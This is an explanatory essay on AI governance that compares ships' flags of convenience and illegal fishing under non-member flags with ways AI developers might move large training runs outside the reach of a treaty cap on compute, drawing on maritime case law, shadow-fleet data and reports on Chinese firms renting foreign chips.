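# Flags of convenience and illegal fishing as an analogy for moving AI training offshore

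## Ship flags, fishing treaties and limits on AI training: the background

A flag of convenience is the flag of a state with which a ship's owner has no real connection. Owners choose such flags because they are cheap or because the flag state exercises little control, and some fishing companies choose them to escape catch limits. Several writers on AI governance expect AI developers to do much the same. If states agreed to limit the size of the models anyone may train, a developer could move its training to a state that never signed the agreement, or to one that signed but does not check compliance.

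International law has no legislature or police force of its own. States agree on rules, and each state applies them to the people, companies and ships under its authority. A fishing quota or a limit on AI training therefore constrains a company only if the state with authority over it has accepted the rule and enforces it, and a company can sometimes avoid the rule by coming under another state's authority. This is usually called regulatory arbitrage, where, in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks, "firms relocate to avoid stricter rules".

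### Flags, waters and ports

A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it and lets it fly the national flag. The law of that state, called the flag state, applies on board, and Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) obliges the state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over the ship. On the high seas, the waters beyond any state's zone, only the flag state has authority over the ship, apart from a few exceptions in treaties. If officers on another state's patrol boat find a trawler breaking a catch limit there, they can record what they see and complain to the flag state, but they usually cannot board without its agreement. Each state sets its own conditions for registration, and many run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships.

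A coastal state holds the rights to exploit, conserve and manage the fish in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 nautical miles from the shore, whatever flag a vessel flies. On the high seas, the flag state alone is in charge. The high seas cover about 45% of the planet, but about 95% of the world's marine catch comes from the coastal zones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Illegal, Unreported, and Unregulated (IUU) Fishing* (2024). The high seas still matter more than their share of the catch, because tuna and other migratory fish move between them and the coastal zones, so a fleet that strips a stock on the high seas also removes it from coastal waters.

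States have set up regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs) for such stocks. These are treaty bodies that set catch limits for a sea area or a species. One, for example, manages Atlantic tuna. Their coverage is patchy, and some parts of the high seas have no fishing rules at all.

A port state is the state whose port a foreign ship enters. It may set conditions for entry, fuel, repairs and unloading. A catch has to come ashore somewhere before it reaches shops, so the port state has leverage over the vessel that other states lack at sea.

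### Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing

The term "illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing" covers conduct with quite different legal status. The standard definitions come from FAO (2001), a voluntary plan of action from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The organization's fisheries committee adopted the plan after hearing that IUU fishing was increasing, some of it under flags of convenience.

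Illegal fishing includes fishing in a state's waters without its permission or against its laws. It also includes fishing by a vessel that flies the flag of a member of a regional fisheries body and breaks measures that bind that member. Fishing is unreported if the rules require a vessel to report its catch to the national authority or the regional body and the vessel hides or misstates it. Unregulated fishing covers vessels that fish in a regional body's area, contrary to its measures, under the flag of a non-member state or no flag. It also covers fishing where no measures exist, if the fishing conflicts with the flag state's general duty to conserve marine life.

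Suppose two trawlers fish the same waters and each takes fifty tonnes more than the regional fisheries body allows. The trawler flying a member's flag is fishing illegally, while the fishing of the one flying a non-member's flag is classed as unregulated, although both do the same damage to the stock. The FAO acknowledges that some unregulated fishing violates no applicable international law.

The Congressional Research Service lists flags of convenience as one driver of IUU fishing, along with high profits, weak enforcement on the high seas and government subsidies. It also reports estimates that IUU fishing costs law-abiding seafood producers tens of billions of dollars a year. Those estimates cover all IUU fishing, including local boats poaching in their own state's waters, so they don't measure what fleets gain by changing flag.

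### Why a treaty stops at its members

The position of the non-member's trawler follows from a general rule in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party unless that state consents. A state that stays out of a fishing treaty therefore has no duty under it merely because many other states have joined.

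A non-party can still be bound by the rule if it accepts the obligation expressly and in writing (Article 35) or if the rule becomes international custom (Article 38). States sometimes follow rules from treaties they have not joined. The United States, for example, has never ratified the Convention on the Law of the Sea but generally abides by parts of it under a 1983 presidential proclamation. But custom grows out of consistent practice by many states that regard the practice as legally required, and a new limit on AI training would start without any such practice.

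Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty binds each party in respect of its entire territory unless the parties intend otherwise. A ship keeps its nationality wherever it sails, and its owner can change that nationality by reflagging it. A data centre on land, by contrast, is in one state's territory, so the simplest way to avoid a treaty's limits on a training run is to run the computation outside the parties' territory.

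### Training runs and compute caps

A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those parameters. Its size is measured by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, known as floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers perform these steps on AI chips, which are processors specialised for such arithmetic, and training the largest models requires many thousands of chips working together in data centres. A compute cap is a legal limit on the FLOP that a training run may use.

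The most detailed proposal for one comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and they wrote out a full draft treaty, with the United States and China at its head. Its main thresholds are these:

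| What the draft covers | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any smaller training run | above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| A cluster of AI chips | above 16 H100-equivalents | Declaration and a monitored site |

The draft's unit of computing capacity is the speed of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross that threshold by accident. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The state would first have to hand over the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give supervised access to the data. The treaty's technical body could also grant exceptions, such as for medical systems or self-driving cars.

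The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, and twice that in an 8-bit format. If a developer uses the 8-bit format and keeps the chips busy half the time, sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a small undeclared cluster could reach the monitored range, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, in about 7.3 days. Reaching the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about two years.

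Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computation goes into them. They limit computation, measured in FLOP, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. But by an estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^23, well under the ban's threshold. For this reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses.

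The cap would immediately forbid training runs of a size that leading companies already carry out, giving them an obvious reason to look for a way around it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP.

None of this is law, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet. No treaty in force appears to cap the size of training runs. Where laws or policies have included FLOP thresholds, the thresholds have triggered reporting duties. President Biden's executive order on AI, as Lawfare described it, required companies to report training plans at the scale of 10^26 FLOP and cloud providers to identify their customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose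 models with "systemic risk" must notify the EU's AI Office, but they may still train the models once they have done so. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post on detecting hidden training, proposes using this duty to help find undeclared data centres.

### Who has made the comparison

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, uses flags of convenience as a warning, though he gives ships one paragraph and draws mainly on offshore finance. He is a security scholar at the University at Albany and a former intelligence analyst. He imagines a firm that wants to sway an election in a neighbouring country with AI-written misinformation, which its home state forbids. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from an Irish firm, buys data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Ships are huge, physical and simple to track,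 yet their owners have escaped regulation by registering them in places like Panama and Liberia, so Nussbaum expects that "virtual and digital assets" will be even harder to control.

That inference holds better for using AI than for training it. A finished model is a file that someone can copy across a border in an afternoon. A large training run needs a building full of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. But being easy to find has not been enough to bring ships under control. Other states can see a Panamanian-flagged tanker owned by a Greek company, but they lack authority over it. They could also lack authority over an easily visible data centre in a state outside the treaty.

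Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, which first appeared in The Daily Economy in July 2025, uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose. It welcomes "flags of convenience" for AI as competition between governments, and names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as attractive homes for start-ups. It also warns that AI companies might leave the United States, as shipping did, if Washington began to license their products. The United States registered half of the world's shipping capacity in the 1950s and registers 0.57% now.

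That argument is directed at national licensing and tax, and it is weaker against a treaty cap. Competition between governments puts pressure on them to fix a bad rule when the harm falls on the people who live under it. The case for a cap rests on harm that crosses borders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an AI system may cause harm in countries other than the one where its developer built or trained it. The report also lists drawbacks of international coordination: less sovereignty, less room for states to experiment, and slow negotiations. The four havens also differ in what they can offer. Estonia can offer a start-up low taxes, but as a member of the European Union it cannot offer an exit from EU law on AI.

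Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), makes the same point with a story about merchants who dodged a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. He thinks a single world regulator is unlikely and wants states to recognise each other's safety certificates instead. AI companies have used the prediction too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the argument, reports OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will push AI development towards states with minimal oversight. The same forecast can be used to argue either that a state should regulate less or that states should regulate together.

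### Lax parties and non-parties

A company that wants to escape a treaty can look for a country that has not joined it, or one that has joined but does not enforce it. FAO explained that earlier fishing agreements had failed because states lacked the political will, capacity and resources to join and implement them.

A developer might want to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It could rent a data centre in a state that has joined the treaty but whose regulator never visits. The training run would break the treaty, and so would the state, which has promised not to permit such training within its jurisdiction. Other parties could demand an inspection and would have a legal complaint, but they would have difficulty finding out about the run and then getting a reluctant government to act.

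If the developer instead rents computing capacity in a non-party, the host state has broken no promise, and the developer may announce the run publicly. Unless the developer's home state has rules that apply to it abroad, the other governments have nothing to enforce. They can only use what the host or the developer wants from them, such as customers or chips, as leverage. The draft already does some of this through a presumption against selling AI chips to non-parties.

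A state can also leave a treaty it has joined. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to withdraw on the terms that the treaty provides. This limits how much pressure can be put on a lax party, because a government that earns more from its foreign customers than from its membership can withdraw.

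## How ships and fishing vessels escape rules by changing flag

An owner can switch a ship to another state's law without changing the hull, the crew or the trade. The process is nearly all paperwork, and a tanker that has lost one flag can often get another within days.

### Changing flag, step by step

The owner usually starts by forming a company whose only asset is the ship. The company may be in the new flag state or in a third country, and its directors may be lawyers or agents acting for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls the ship and takes the profit. If a court fines the company, or an oil spill leaves it with debts, creditors can collect little beyond the ship.

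The company then applies to a registry, the office that keeps a state's list of ships. Many registries are private businesses licensed by the government, and some are based outside the flag state. In 2018 Gabon authorised Intershipping Services, a firm in the United Arab Emirates, to run its register. By 2024 Gabon's was the world's fastest-growing register by tonnage, according to Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, a legal study of ship nationality. But companies also run the registers of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which he counts as responsible flag states, so private management does not by itself mean a register is lax.

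The applicant pays a fee and shows that the ship's previous registration has ended. The registry issues a provisional certificate and later a permanent one. For example, the tanker Saiga moved in 1997 from Malta's register to that of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean state. According to the French text of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's judgment *Navire « SAIGA » (No. 2)* (1999), Saint Vincent registered the ship provisionally on 12 March and issued a provisional certificate on 14 April. Its law required a year's fee with the application, and the former owner had to prove that the earlier registration was over.

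The ship's provisional certificate expired on 12 September, and the permanent one was not issued until 28 November. Guinea arrested the ship between those dates and argued that it had no nationality at the time. Saint Vincent answered that a certificate, like a passport, proves nationality but does not create it. The tribunal found that Guinea had not shown that the registration had lapsed, so the eleven-week gap between certificates did not harm the owner.

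After a ship changes flag, the crew paints a new home port on the stern and the ship broadcasts a new radio identity. *Flags of Deceit*, Brunila's 2026 study of sanctioned ships, explains that a ship has two identifying numbers. The number from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, stays with the hull for life. The radio number changes with the flag, and its first three digits identify the flag state. Anyone with the IMO number can therefore follow a ship from flag to flag if the number is reported honestly, but the ship can still escape rules by reflagging.

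### What the law asks of a flag state

Three articles of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea govern changes of flag. Under Article 91, each state sets its own conditions for giving ships its nationality. The article also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but it does not define the link or specify any consequence if there is none.

Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship may sail under only one flag, and the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas. A ship may not change flag during a voyage or in a port of call unless its ownership has really changed or it has moved to another register. If it uses two flags for convenience, other states may treat it as having no nationality. These rules prohibit a captain from swapping flags to dodge a patrol boat, but they allow an owner to move a ship properly from one register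 to another.

Article 94 of the United Nations convention lists what the flag state must do in return. It must keep a register, have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, make sure the officers are competent, and hold an inquiry into serious accidents on the high seas. If another state has clear grounds to think that the flag state is failing in these duties, it may report the facts. The flag state must then investigate and, "if appropriate", fix the problem, but in effect it judges its own case. The IMO has audited its members' performance since 2006, and the audits became compulsory in 2016, but it cannot order a member to correct what the auditors find.

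Exclusive jurisdiction protects a ship from foreign criminal law as well as from boarding. The Norstar, a tanker under Panama's flag, sold fuel to yachts on the high seas. Italy suspected tax fraud and had Spain arrest the ship in Palma de Mallorca. In 2019 ITLOS ruled against Italy because refuelling other vessels on the high seas is part of the freedom of navigation. The tribunal's president returned to this point in ITLOS's *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (2026). Although the arrest took place in port, Italy breached the Convention by applying its law to what a foreign ship did on the high seas.

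### The genuine link in court

Guinea tried to use the words "genuine link" to challenge a flag of convenience in the Saiga case. It had arrested the Saiga for selling fuel to fishing vessels off the West African coast. A Cypriot company owned the ship, a Scottish firm managed it and Ukrainians crewed it. When Saint Vincent, the flag state, sued, Guinea replied that a state without authority over a ship's owner or operator cannot control the ship, and that other states need not recognise such a flag.

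The tribunal rejected this argument in ITLOS's *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999). It noted that Articles 91, 92 and 94 do not specify what follows if the link is missing. In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission drafted a clause that made the link a condition for recognition by other states, but governments left it out of the 1958 treaty on the high seas, and the 1982 Convention followed the 1958 text. Article 94 lets a dissatisfied state report its concerns but gives it no right to disregard the flag. The tribunal concluded that the link exists to make flag states carry out their duties better, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. It also found that Guinea had not proved that the link was missing.

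The tribunal revisited the genuine link in a case about a second tanker. According to ITLOS's *Judgment in the M/V "Virginia G" Case (Panama/Guinea-Bissau)* (2014), Guinea-Bissau arrested the Panamanian-flagged Virginia G in August 2009 for refuelling foreign fishing vessels in its exclusive economic zone, and confiscated the ship and its fuel six days later. Guinea-Bissau, too, denied that there was a genuine link between the ship and its flag state. The tribunal held to its earlier view that a state can grant its flag without first showing such a link, but must exercise effective control over the ship once it is registered. On this reading, Article 91 adds almost nothing to Article 94. The tribunal could have required flag states to establish some tie to the owner at registration without letting other states reject the flag.

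Governments had meanwhile failed to fill the gap by treaty. A 1986 convention would have required the flag state or its nationals to take part in owning or crewing the ships on its register, but it never entered into force.

The tribunal's caution is defensible on practical grounds. More than 70% of the world's merchant tonnage is in open registries, and a ruling for Guinea would have put the nationality of all those ships in doubt. The owner's address is also a poor guide to how well the flag state controls a ship. A small state with few resources, such as the Marshall Islands, can supervise a large fleet through offices in major ports, specialist inspection companies and the threat of striking bad ships off the register.

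Cavalcanti de Mello Filho accepts this but argues that the tribunal still went too far by treating two separate acts as one. In his view, a state may accept that Gabon has validly registered a tanker, so that the tanker is not stateless, and still refuse to treat Gabon's authority over it as exclusive. He would allow this only on clear evidence that the flag state is unwilling to control its ships, and only after reports and diplomatic contact. He also disputes the drafting history. El Salvador proposed deleting the clause on recognition in 1958 because the clause seemed to offend against sovereignty, and no other delegation commented on it in the plenary. That is weak evidence that governments meant to rule out non-recognition altogether.

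The historical point is good, but it removes only one of the tribunal's reasons and doesn't establish a rule that permits the refusal. Some of Cavalcanti de Mello Filho's precedents are also very old, including a British order of the 1820s to seize armed Greek merchant ships that the Greek authorities could not restrain. A navy that boarded a Gabonese tanker on this theory would have to persuade a tribunal that has ruled the other way twice. The theory would help even less against a data centre. It assumes that exclusive authority carries a duty to protect other states' rights, an idea he finds much more powerful at sea, which all states share, than on land, where one state is sovereign.

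### Lax flag states and the shadow fleet

Panama's register attracted its first foreign customers in the 1920s, when American owners moved passenger ships there to keep serving alcohol during Prohibition, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Before the United States entered the Second World War, other owners used Panama's flag to carry supplies to Britain and its allies through waters that American law had closed to American ships. After the war, owners came mainly for low taxes and cheap crews. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now account for over 40% of the world's shipping capacity.

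Trade unions campaigned against flags of convenience for decades. The International Labour Organization and the IMO imposed more duties on every flag state and encouraged inspection in port, rather than attacking open registries directly. The largest registries gradually became respectable, and the ships that respectable registries didn't want moved to other flags.

Many of those ships belong to the shadow fleet, a group of old tankers with obscure owners that carry oil for Russia, Iran and Venezuela in defiance of sanctions. Estimates of its size range from about 600 tankers to 1,942 ships, depending on what they include. The fleet grew quickly after the G7 countries put a price cap on Russian oil in late 2022.

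The fleet avoids both safety and pollution rules and oil sanctions, but its flag states are generally bound only by the former. Most have joined the main safety and pollution treaties, so a state that lets a decrepit tanker sail without proper surveys is failing to enforce rules it has accepted. The American, British and EU sanctions on Russian oil do not bind Gabon or Cameroon. UN sanctions on North Korea do bind every UN member, but ships have broken those for years too. A single permissive flag can help an owner evade all three sets of rules.

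In RUSI's clearest example, Liberia removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, a Russian state-owned shipping company, from its register, and Gabon quickly registered them. No binding rule required Gabon's registry to ask Liberia why it had removed the ships. Registries can share such information through a voluntary database, but only 13 belong to it. In July 2025, Britain and the European Union sanctioned Intershipping Services, the firm running Gabon's register.

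Pressure on individual flag states gets results. Panama has removed more than 650 vessels from its register since 2019 and has announced that it will stop registering tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old. The small states that take on this business may not earn much from it. The Cook Islands registered around 50 ageing tankers in 2024, while its government was projecting income from the register of only NZ$66,000 a year, which one lawsuit could use up. But an owner needs only one willing registry. RUSI names Cameroon, Comoros, Gambia, Honduras, Mongolia, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone and Tanzania as registries that have emerged to serve the fleet, so a government that persuades one of them to change still has several others to persuade.

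Some owners no longer register their ships and instead fly a false flag, claiming a registration that the state never granted. The maritime data company Windward found that nearly 40% of Iranian-linked tankers did this. In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker Kiwala, which was flying Djibouti's flag but was not on its register. In August the Blue, carrying Russian crude to India, appeared off Ireland under a false Benin flag. A false flag costs almost nothing, but a ship flying one loses the main benefit of a real flag, because it counts as stateless and other states may enforce their laws against it. Owners probably take that risk mainly when real flags have become hard to get, so the spread of false flags is some evidence that the pressure on registries is working.

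Brunila has measured the movement between flags. On 9 February 2026 he collected the records of 807 ships in the Russian shadow fleet from OpenSanctions, a public database of sanctions, and found flag data for 797. The median ship had already had three earlier flags. He then counted the ships under each flag, now and in the past, dividing each ship equally among its flags, so that a ship with three past flags adds a third of a ship to each of the three totals. The figures for seven of the flags, rounded, are these:

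| Flag | Ships now | Ships in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | 157 | 57 |
| Russia | 80 | 4 |
| Sierra Leone | 62 | 5 |
| Cameroon | 52 | 3 |
| Liberia | 38 | 95 |
| Marshall Islands | 4 | 70 |
| Malta | 1 | 50 |

Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Malta now flag fewer of these ships, while Sierra Leone, Cameroon and Russia itself flag more. Panama has deregistered many ships but is still the most common flag in the sample. These patterns are changing quickly, and by early 2026 Cameroon had begun removing ships from its register.

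The data list each ship's past flags without dates or order, so they cannot show whether a ship changed flag before or after a government sanctioned it. They also lack a comparison group of ordinary tankers, which change flag when they are sold. Brunila thinks the departures from Greece, Germany and Denmark mostly reflect real sales. His study shows which flags sanctioned ships have flown, but the evidence that they changed flag to escape control comes from cases like Sovcomflot's. He also found that the sanctioned ships are 20.6 years old on average, compared with about 13 for tankers worldwide, and that their age varies little from one flag to another.

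### Fishing under the flag of a non-member

A fishing company can escape a catch limit by choosing a flag state that has never accepted it, which is simpler than finding a negligent regulator. The Convention on the Law of the Sea gives every state the right to have its nationals fish on the high seas, subject to its treaty obligations and a general duty to conserve. According to the text on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties, states that exploit the same stock "shall enter into negotiations" over conservation and, "as appropriate", set up regional fisheries bodies, but a state can negotiate for a long time without accepting a quota.

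A vessel that swaps a member's flag for a non-member's can return to the same water the next day and fish without being bound by the catch limit. If the members learn of its catch, they still count it against the stock and may have to cut their own quotas to compensate.

The Patagonian toothfish, which restaurants sell as Chilean sea bass, is a slow-growing fish of the cold southern seas, valuable enough to justify long voyages. A regional body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), sets the catch limits in the waters around Antarctica. The Thunder, a trawler built in Norway in 1969, fished there for years under a string of names. Its flags included those of Togo, Mongolia and Nigeria, which were not members of CCAMLR. The members put the ship on their list of illegal vessels in 2006, but on the high seas they could do little more than photograph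 it.

Action from outside the treaty system ended the Thunder's fishing. In December 2014 a ship from the conservation group Sea Shepherd found it in the Southern Ocean and followed it for 110 days. Nigeria removed the Thunder from its register during the chase. In April 2015 the ship sank off São Tomé and Príncipe, apparently scuttled by its own crew. A court there convicted the captain and two engineers of offences that included pollution and forgery, but not of breaching catch limits.

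States have had more success when toothfish boats entered national waters. France and Australia arrested the Camouco, the Monte Confurco, the Grand Prince and the Volga on suspicion of poaching in their zones around remote southern islands. Reflagging did not protect the four boats from arrest. According to Treves, a judge of the tribunal that heard the resulting disputes, all of them had changed flag at least once and had only modest connections with the state whose flag they flew.

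### Two attempts to bind the outsiders

Governments tried to close the gap with the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which covers stocks that migrate or straddle the edge of a coastal zone. Under Article 8(4), only states that belong to the regional body, or agree to apply its measures, may fish the stocks those measures cover. Under Article 17, states that do neither must still cooperate in conserving the stock and must not authorise their vessels to fish for it. The body's members must also take lawful steps to deter vessels that undermine its rules. Article 21 lets members board and inspect such vessels on the high seas if the flag state has joined the Agreement.

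That proviso is the weak point because the Agreement has only about ninety parties, compared with about 170 for the Convention on the Law of the Sea. An owner can therefore still look for a flag state that has joined neither the Agreement nor the regional body.

A state that has joined the Agreement but not CCAMLR now breaks a treaty commitment if it licenses a boat to fish for toothfish, and other governments have a legal complaint against it. Drafters of a cap on AI training could copy this with a strict agreement among the states that have frontier developers and a looser one in which many more states promise only not to host training that breaks the strict one.

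The obligations of a lax flag state were still vague. In 2013 seven West African states, which had foreign vessels fishing illegally in their waters, asked ITLOS what the vessels' flag states were required to do. In its advisory opinion of April 2015, the tribunal answered that a flag state has a duty of due diligence, which means it must take the measures needed to keep its vessels out of IUU fishing. These include monitoring and penalties heavy enough to deter offenders and take away their profits. If another state reports a vessel, the flag state must investigate and tell that state what it has done.

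The flag state must make a proper effort to prevent illegal fishing, but it does not have to guarantee the result. It is liable if it failed to take the necessary measures, and a single illegal catch does not prove that failure. A registry run from an office in another country, with no patrols and no record of issuing fines, would have trouble meeting this standard. But a complaining state must show what the flag state neglected to do, and most of that evidence is in the flag state's own files. The tribunal's opinion is not binding, and it limited this answer to the seven states' own zones, so it did not settle what duties a non-member has when its vessels fish on the high seas.

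### The owner's calculation

An owner who cares only about money will leave the rules behind if the expected profit is positive:

G − C − pL > 0

Here G is the gain from operating outside the rules rather than obeying them. C is the cost of moving and of operating outside the rules, such as the new company, the registry's fee and more expensive services. The probability of being caught is p, and L is the loss if that happens.

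In an invented example, a trawler's owner can earn an extra $3 million a season by ignoring a catch limit.

| | Flag of a lax member | Flag of a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, G | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cost, C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of being caught, p | 10% | 100% |
| Loss if caught, L | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss, pL | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| G − C − pL | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Under the lax member's flag the fishing is illegal, and the owner could lose a ship and catch together worth $8 million. Evasion is still profitable because capture is unlikely. The gain minus the cost of evasion is $2.6 million, so the expected loss would exceed it only if the probability of capture, p, rose above 32.5% (0.325 × $8.0 million = $2.6 million). Better patrols and satellites could conceivably raise p that far.

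The example assumes that everyone knows what the trawler is doing under the non-member's flag. Its owner still does slightly better, because the fishing breaks no rule that binds the flag state, and the only loss is some trouble with buyers and ports. More surveillance would achieve nothing, because p is already 100%. The other states have to raise L or C, or reduce G. A developer that openly trains a model in a state outside a treaty would be in the same position.

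The example also suggests why evaders like old ships. If the trawler were worth $2 million and had already sold its catch, L would be about 2.0, and even certain confiscation at the end of the season would leave the owner $0.6 million ahead. A one-ship company also limits the owner's loss, because it keeps a fine from reaching the owner's other assets.

The formula assumes the owner is indifferent to risk, but someone with only one ship may not risk it even when the odds are favourable. The formula also covers only one season. An owner who expects to be struck off the register can count the price of the next flag as part of C, and as long as that price stays low, deregistration is a running expense.

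States have several countermeasures, which affect different terms. A home state that punishes its own citizens for what their ships do under foreign flags raises L for the beneficial owner. Port inspection raises p, and a port that turns a vessel away also raises C, because the crew must carry the catch further. Blacklists of vessels and flags raise C because registries, ports and buyers become wary of the names on them. Import rules reduce G, because a catch without the right papers sells for less or not at all. Insurers and suppliers that refuse to deal with a ship also raise C. If they withhold something the operation cannot do without, such as AI chips for a training run, G falls to zero.

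## How an AI developer could move training out of a treaty's reach

A shipowner can put a whole ship under another state's law by changing its flag. An AI developer can't do this with a single registration, because its headquarters, researchers, computers and customers can each be in a different country. To escape a treaty limit on training, the developer has to move the computation, but it can leave nearly everything else at home.

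### The parts of a developer

Most parts of a developer have a rough equivalent in shipping:

| Part of a developer | Nearest equivalent at sea | How easily it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company | The owner's main company | By paperwork, though tax and shareholders can slow it |
| Subsidiary | One-ship company | Lawyers can set one up in days or weeks |
| Staff | Crew | Most can work remotely and stay at home |
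| Data-centre site and power supply | None | Cannot move, and a new site can take years |
| Data-centre operator | Ship manager | A customer can switch when a contract ends |
| AI chips | Engine | Easy to ship when new, slow to move once installed |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Catch | Over a cable, in minutes or hours |
| Customers | Fish buyers | Stay where they are |

The main difference from shipping is that a data centre depends on its site for power, while a ship carries its own engine. New capacity can still appear quickly where it is welcome. Contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor has grown from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese business magazine Caijing. But contracted capacity can include unfinished data centres, and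 a developer that needs computers next month has to use what already exists.

Chips are light enough to send anywhere by air, and the billing address is a poor guide to where they end up. Customers billed in Singapore account for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but more than 99% of the chips they buy go to data centres elsewhere, according to Nvidia filings cited in the same article. But once a company has wired thousands of chips into a cluster, it has to shut the cluster down to move them.

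The trained model is the easiest thing to move. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Stored at one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry them across a border in under 40 minutes. The model can go straight from the foreign data centre to the developer's own computers, without passing through a port as a catch must.

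### Four legal routes

Suppose the same developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and its home state has joined the treaty.

A developer could reincorporate, replacing its parent company with one registered in a non-party state. A similar change on paper would be enough for a ship, but it achieves nothing by itself for a developer, because a training run in Virginia takes place on American territory whoever owns the company. Reincorporation helps only if the home state also regulates what its companies do abroad.

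A foreign subsidiary is a separate legal person that can buy or rent computers in its own name. The parent's home law usually does not govern the subsidiary abroad unless a statute extends it there. How much a subsidiary helps a developer avoid a rule depends on whether the rule applies to a place or to a corporate family. American export controls on AI chips contain examples of both. The United States bars sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, and *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported that officials have been examining whether firms used a loophole to ship such chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. But according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary inside the United States is not an export, so the agency that runs the controls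 has little power over it.

The developer could also rent chips from an operator in a non-party state, and its engineers could send code and data over the internet without relocating. Tom's Hardware, a computing news site, reports that Chinese developers who rent Nvidia's newest chips this way get small allocations, face delays on cross-border connections, have little freedom to customise the machines and sometimes have to queue. A company that can rent enough machines may still train its models without much trouble. But large tenants often make long commitments. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, far longer than a shadow-fleet tanker needs to stay with one flag.

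Building a data centre in a non-party state gives the developer the most control, but it also leaves the developer with the most to lose. Construction can take years, and the draft treaty's presumption against selling chips to non-parties could leave the finished building without any. The host government may also raise taxes, demand a share of the business or join the treaty. Unlike a shipowner, who can respond to such changes by switching to another register, the developer can't move the data centre to another country.

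In the owner's calculation, the loss L for a developer that rents is the rent it has already committed, while one that builds could lose the whole site. A developer would therefore probably try renting first, perhaps through a subsidiary. But the operator it rents from may be a company from a treaty state, whose government can give it orders.

### Chinese training in foreign data centres

In the closest real case, Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, to avoid one country's export controls. No treaty limits their training, and their own government encourages AI development.

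The American controls developed around the movement of goods. They covered a chip shipped to China, but mostly did not cover a customer in Shanghai who sent work to a chip in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware described such leasing as legal as long as a compliant third party owned and managed the hardware. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, could police cloud contracts. Tan thinks that BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to its export licences for chips, but chose not to.

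Wallstreetcn lists three uses of foreign computers that were still illegal: renting restricted computing power without permission while on an American blacklist, deceiving the operator about who controls the customer, and shipping the chips on into China. An ordinary company that rented openly under its own name was usually within the law.

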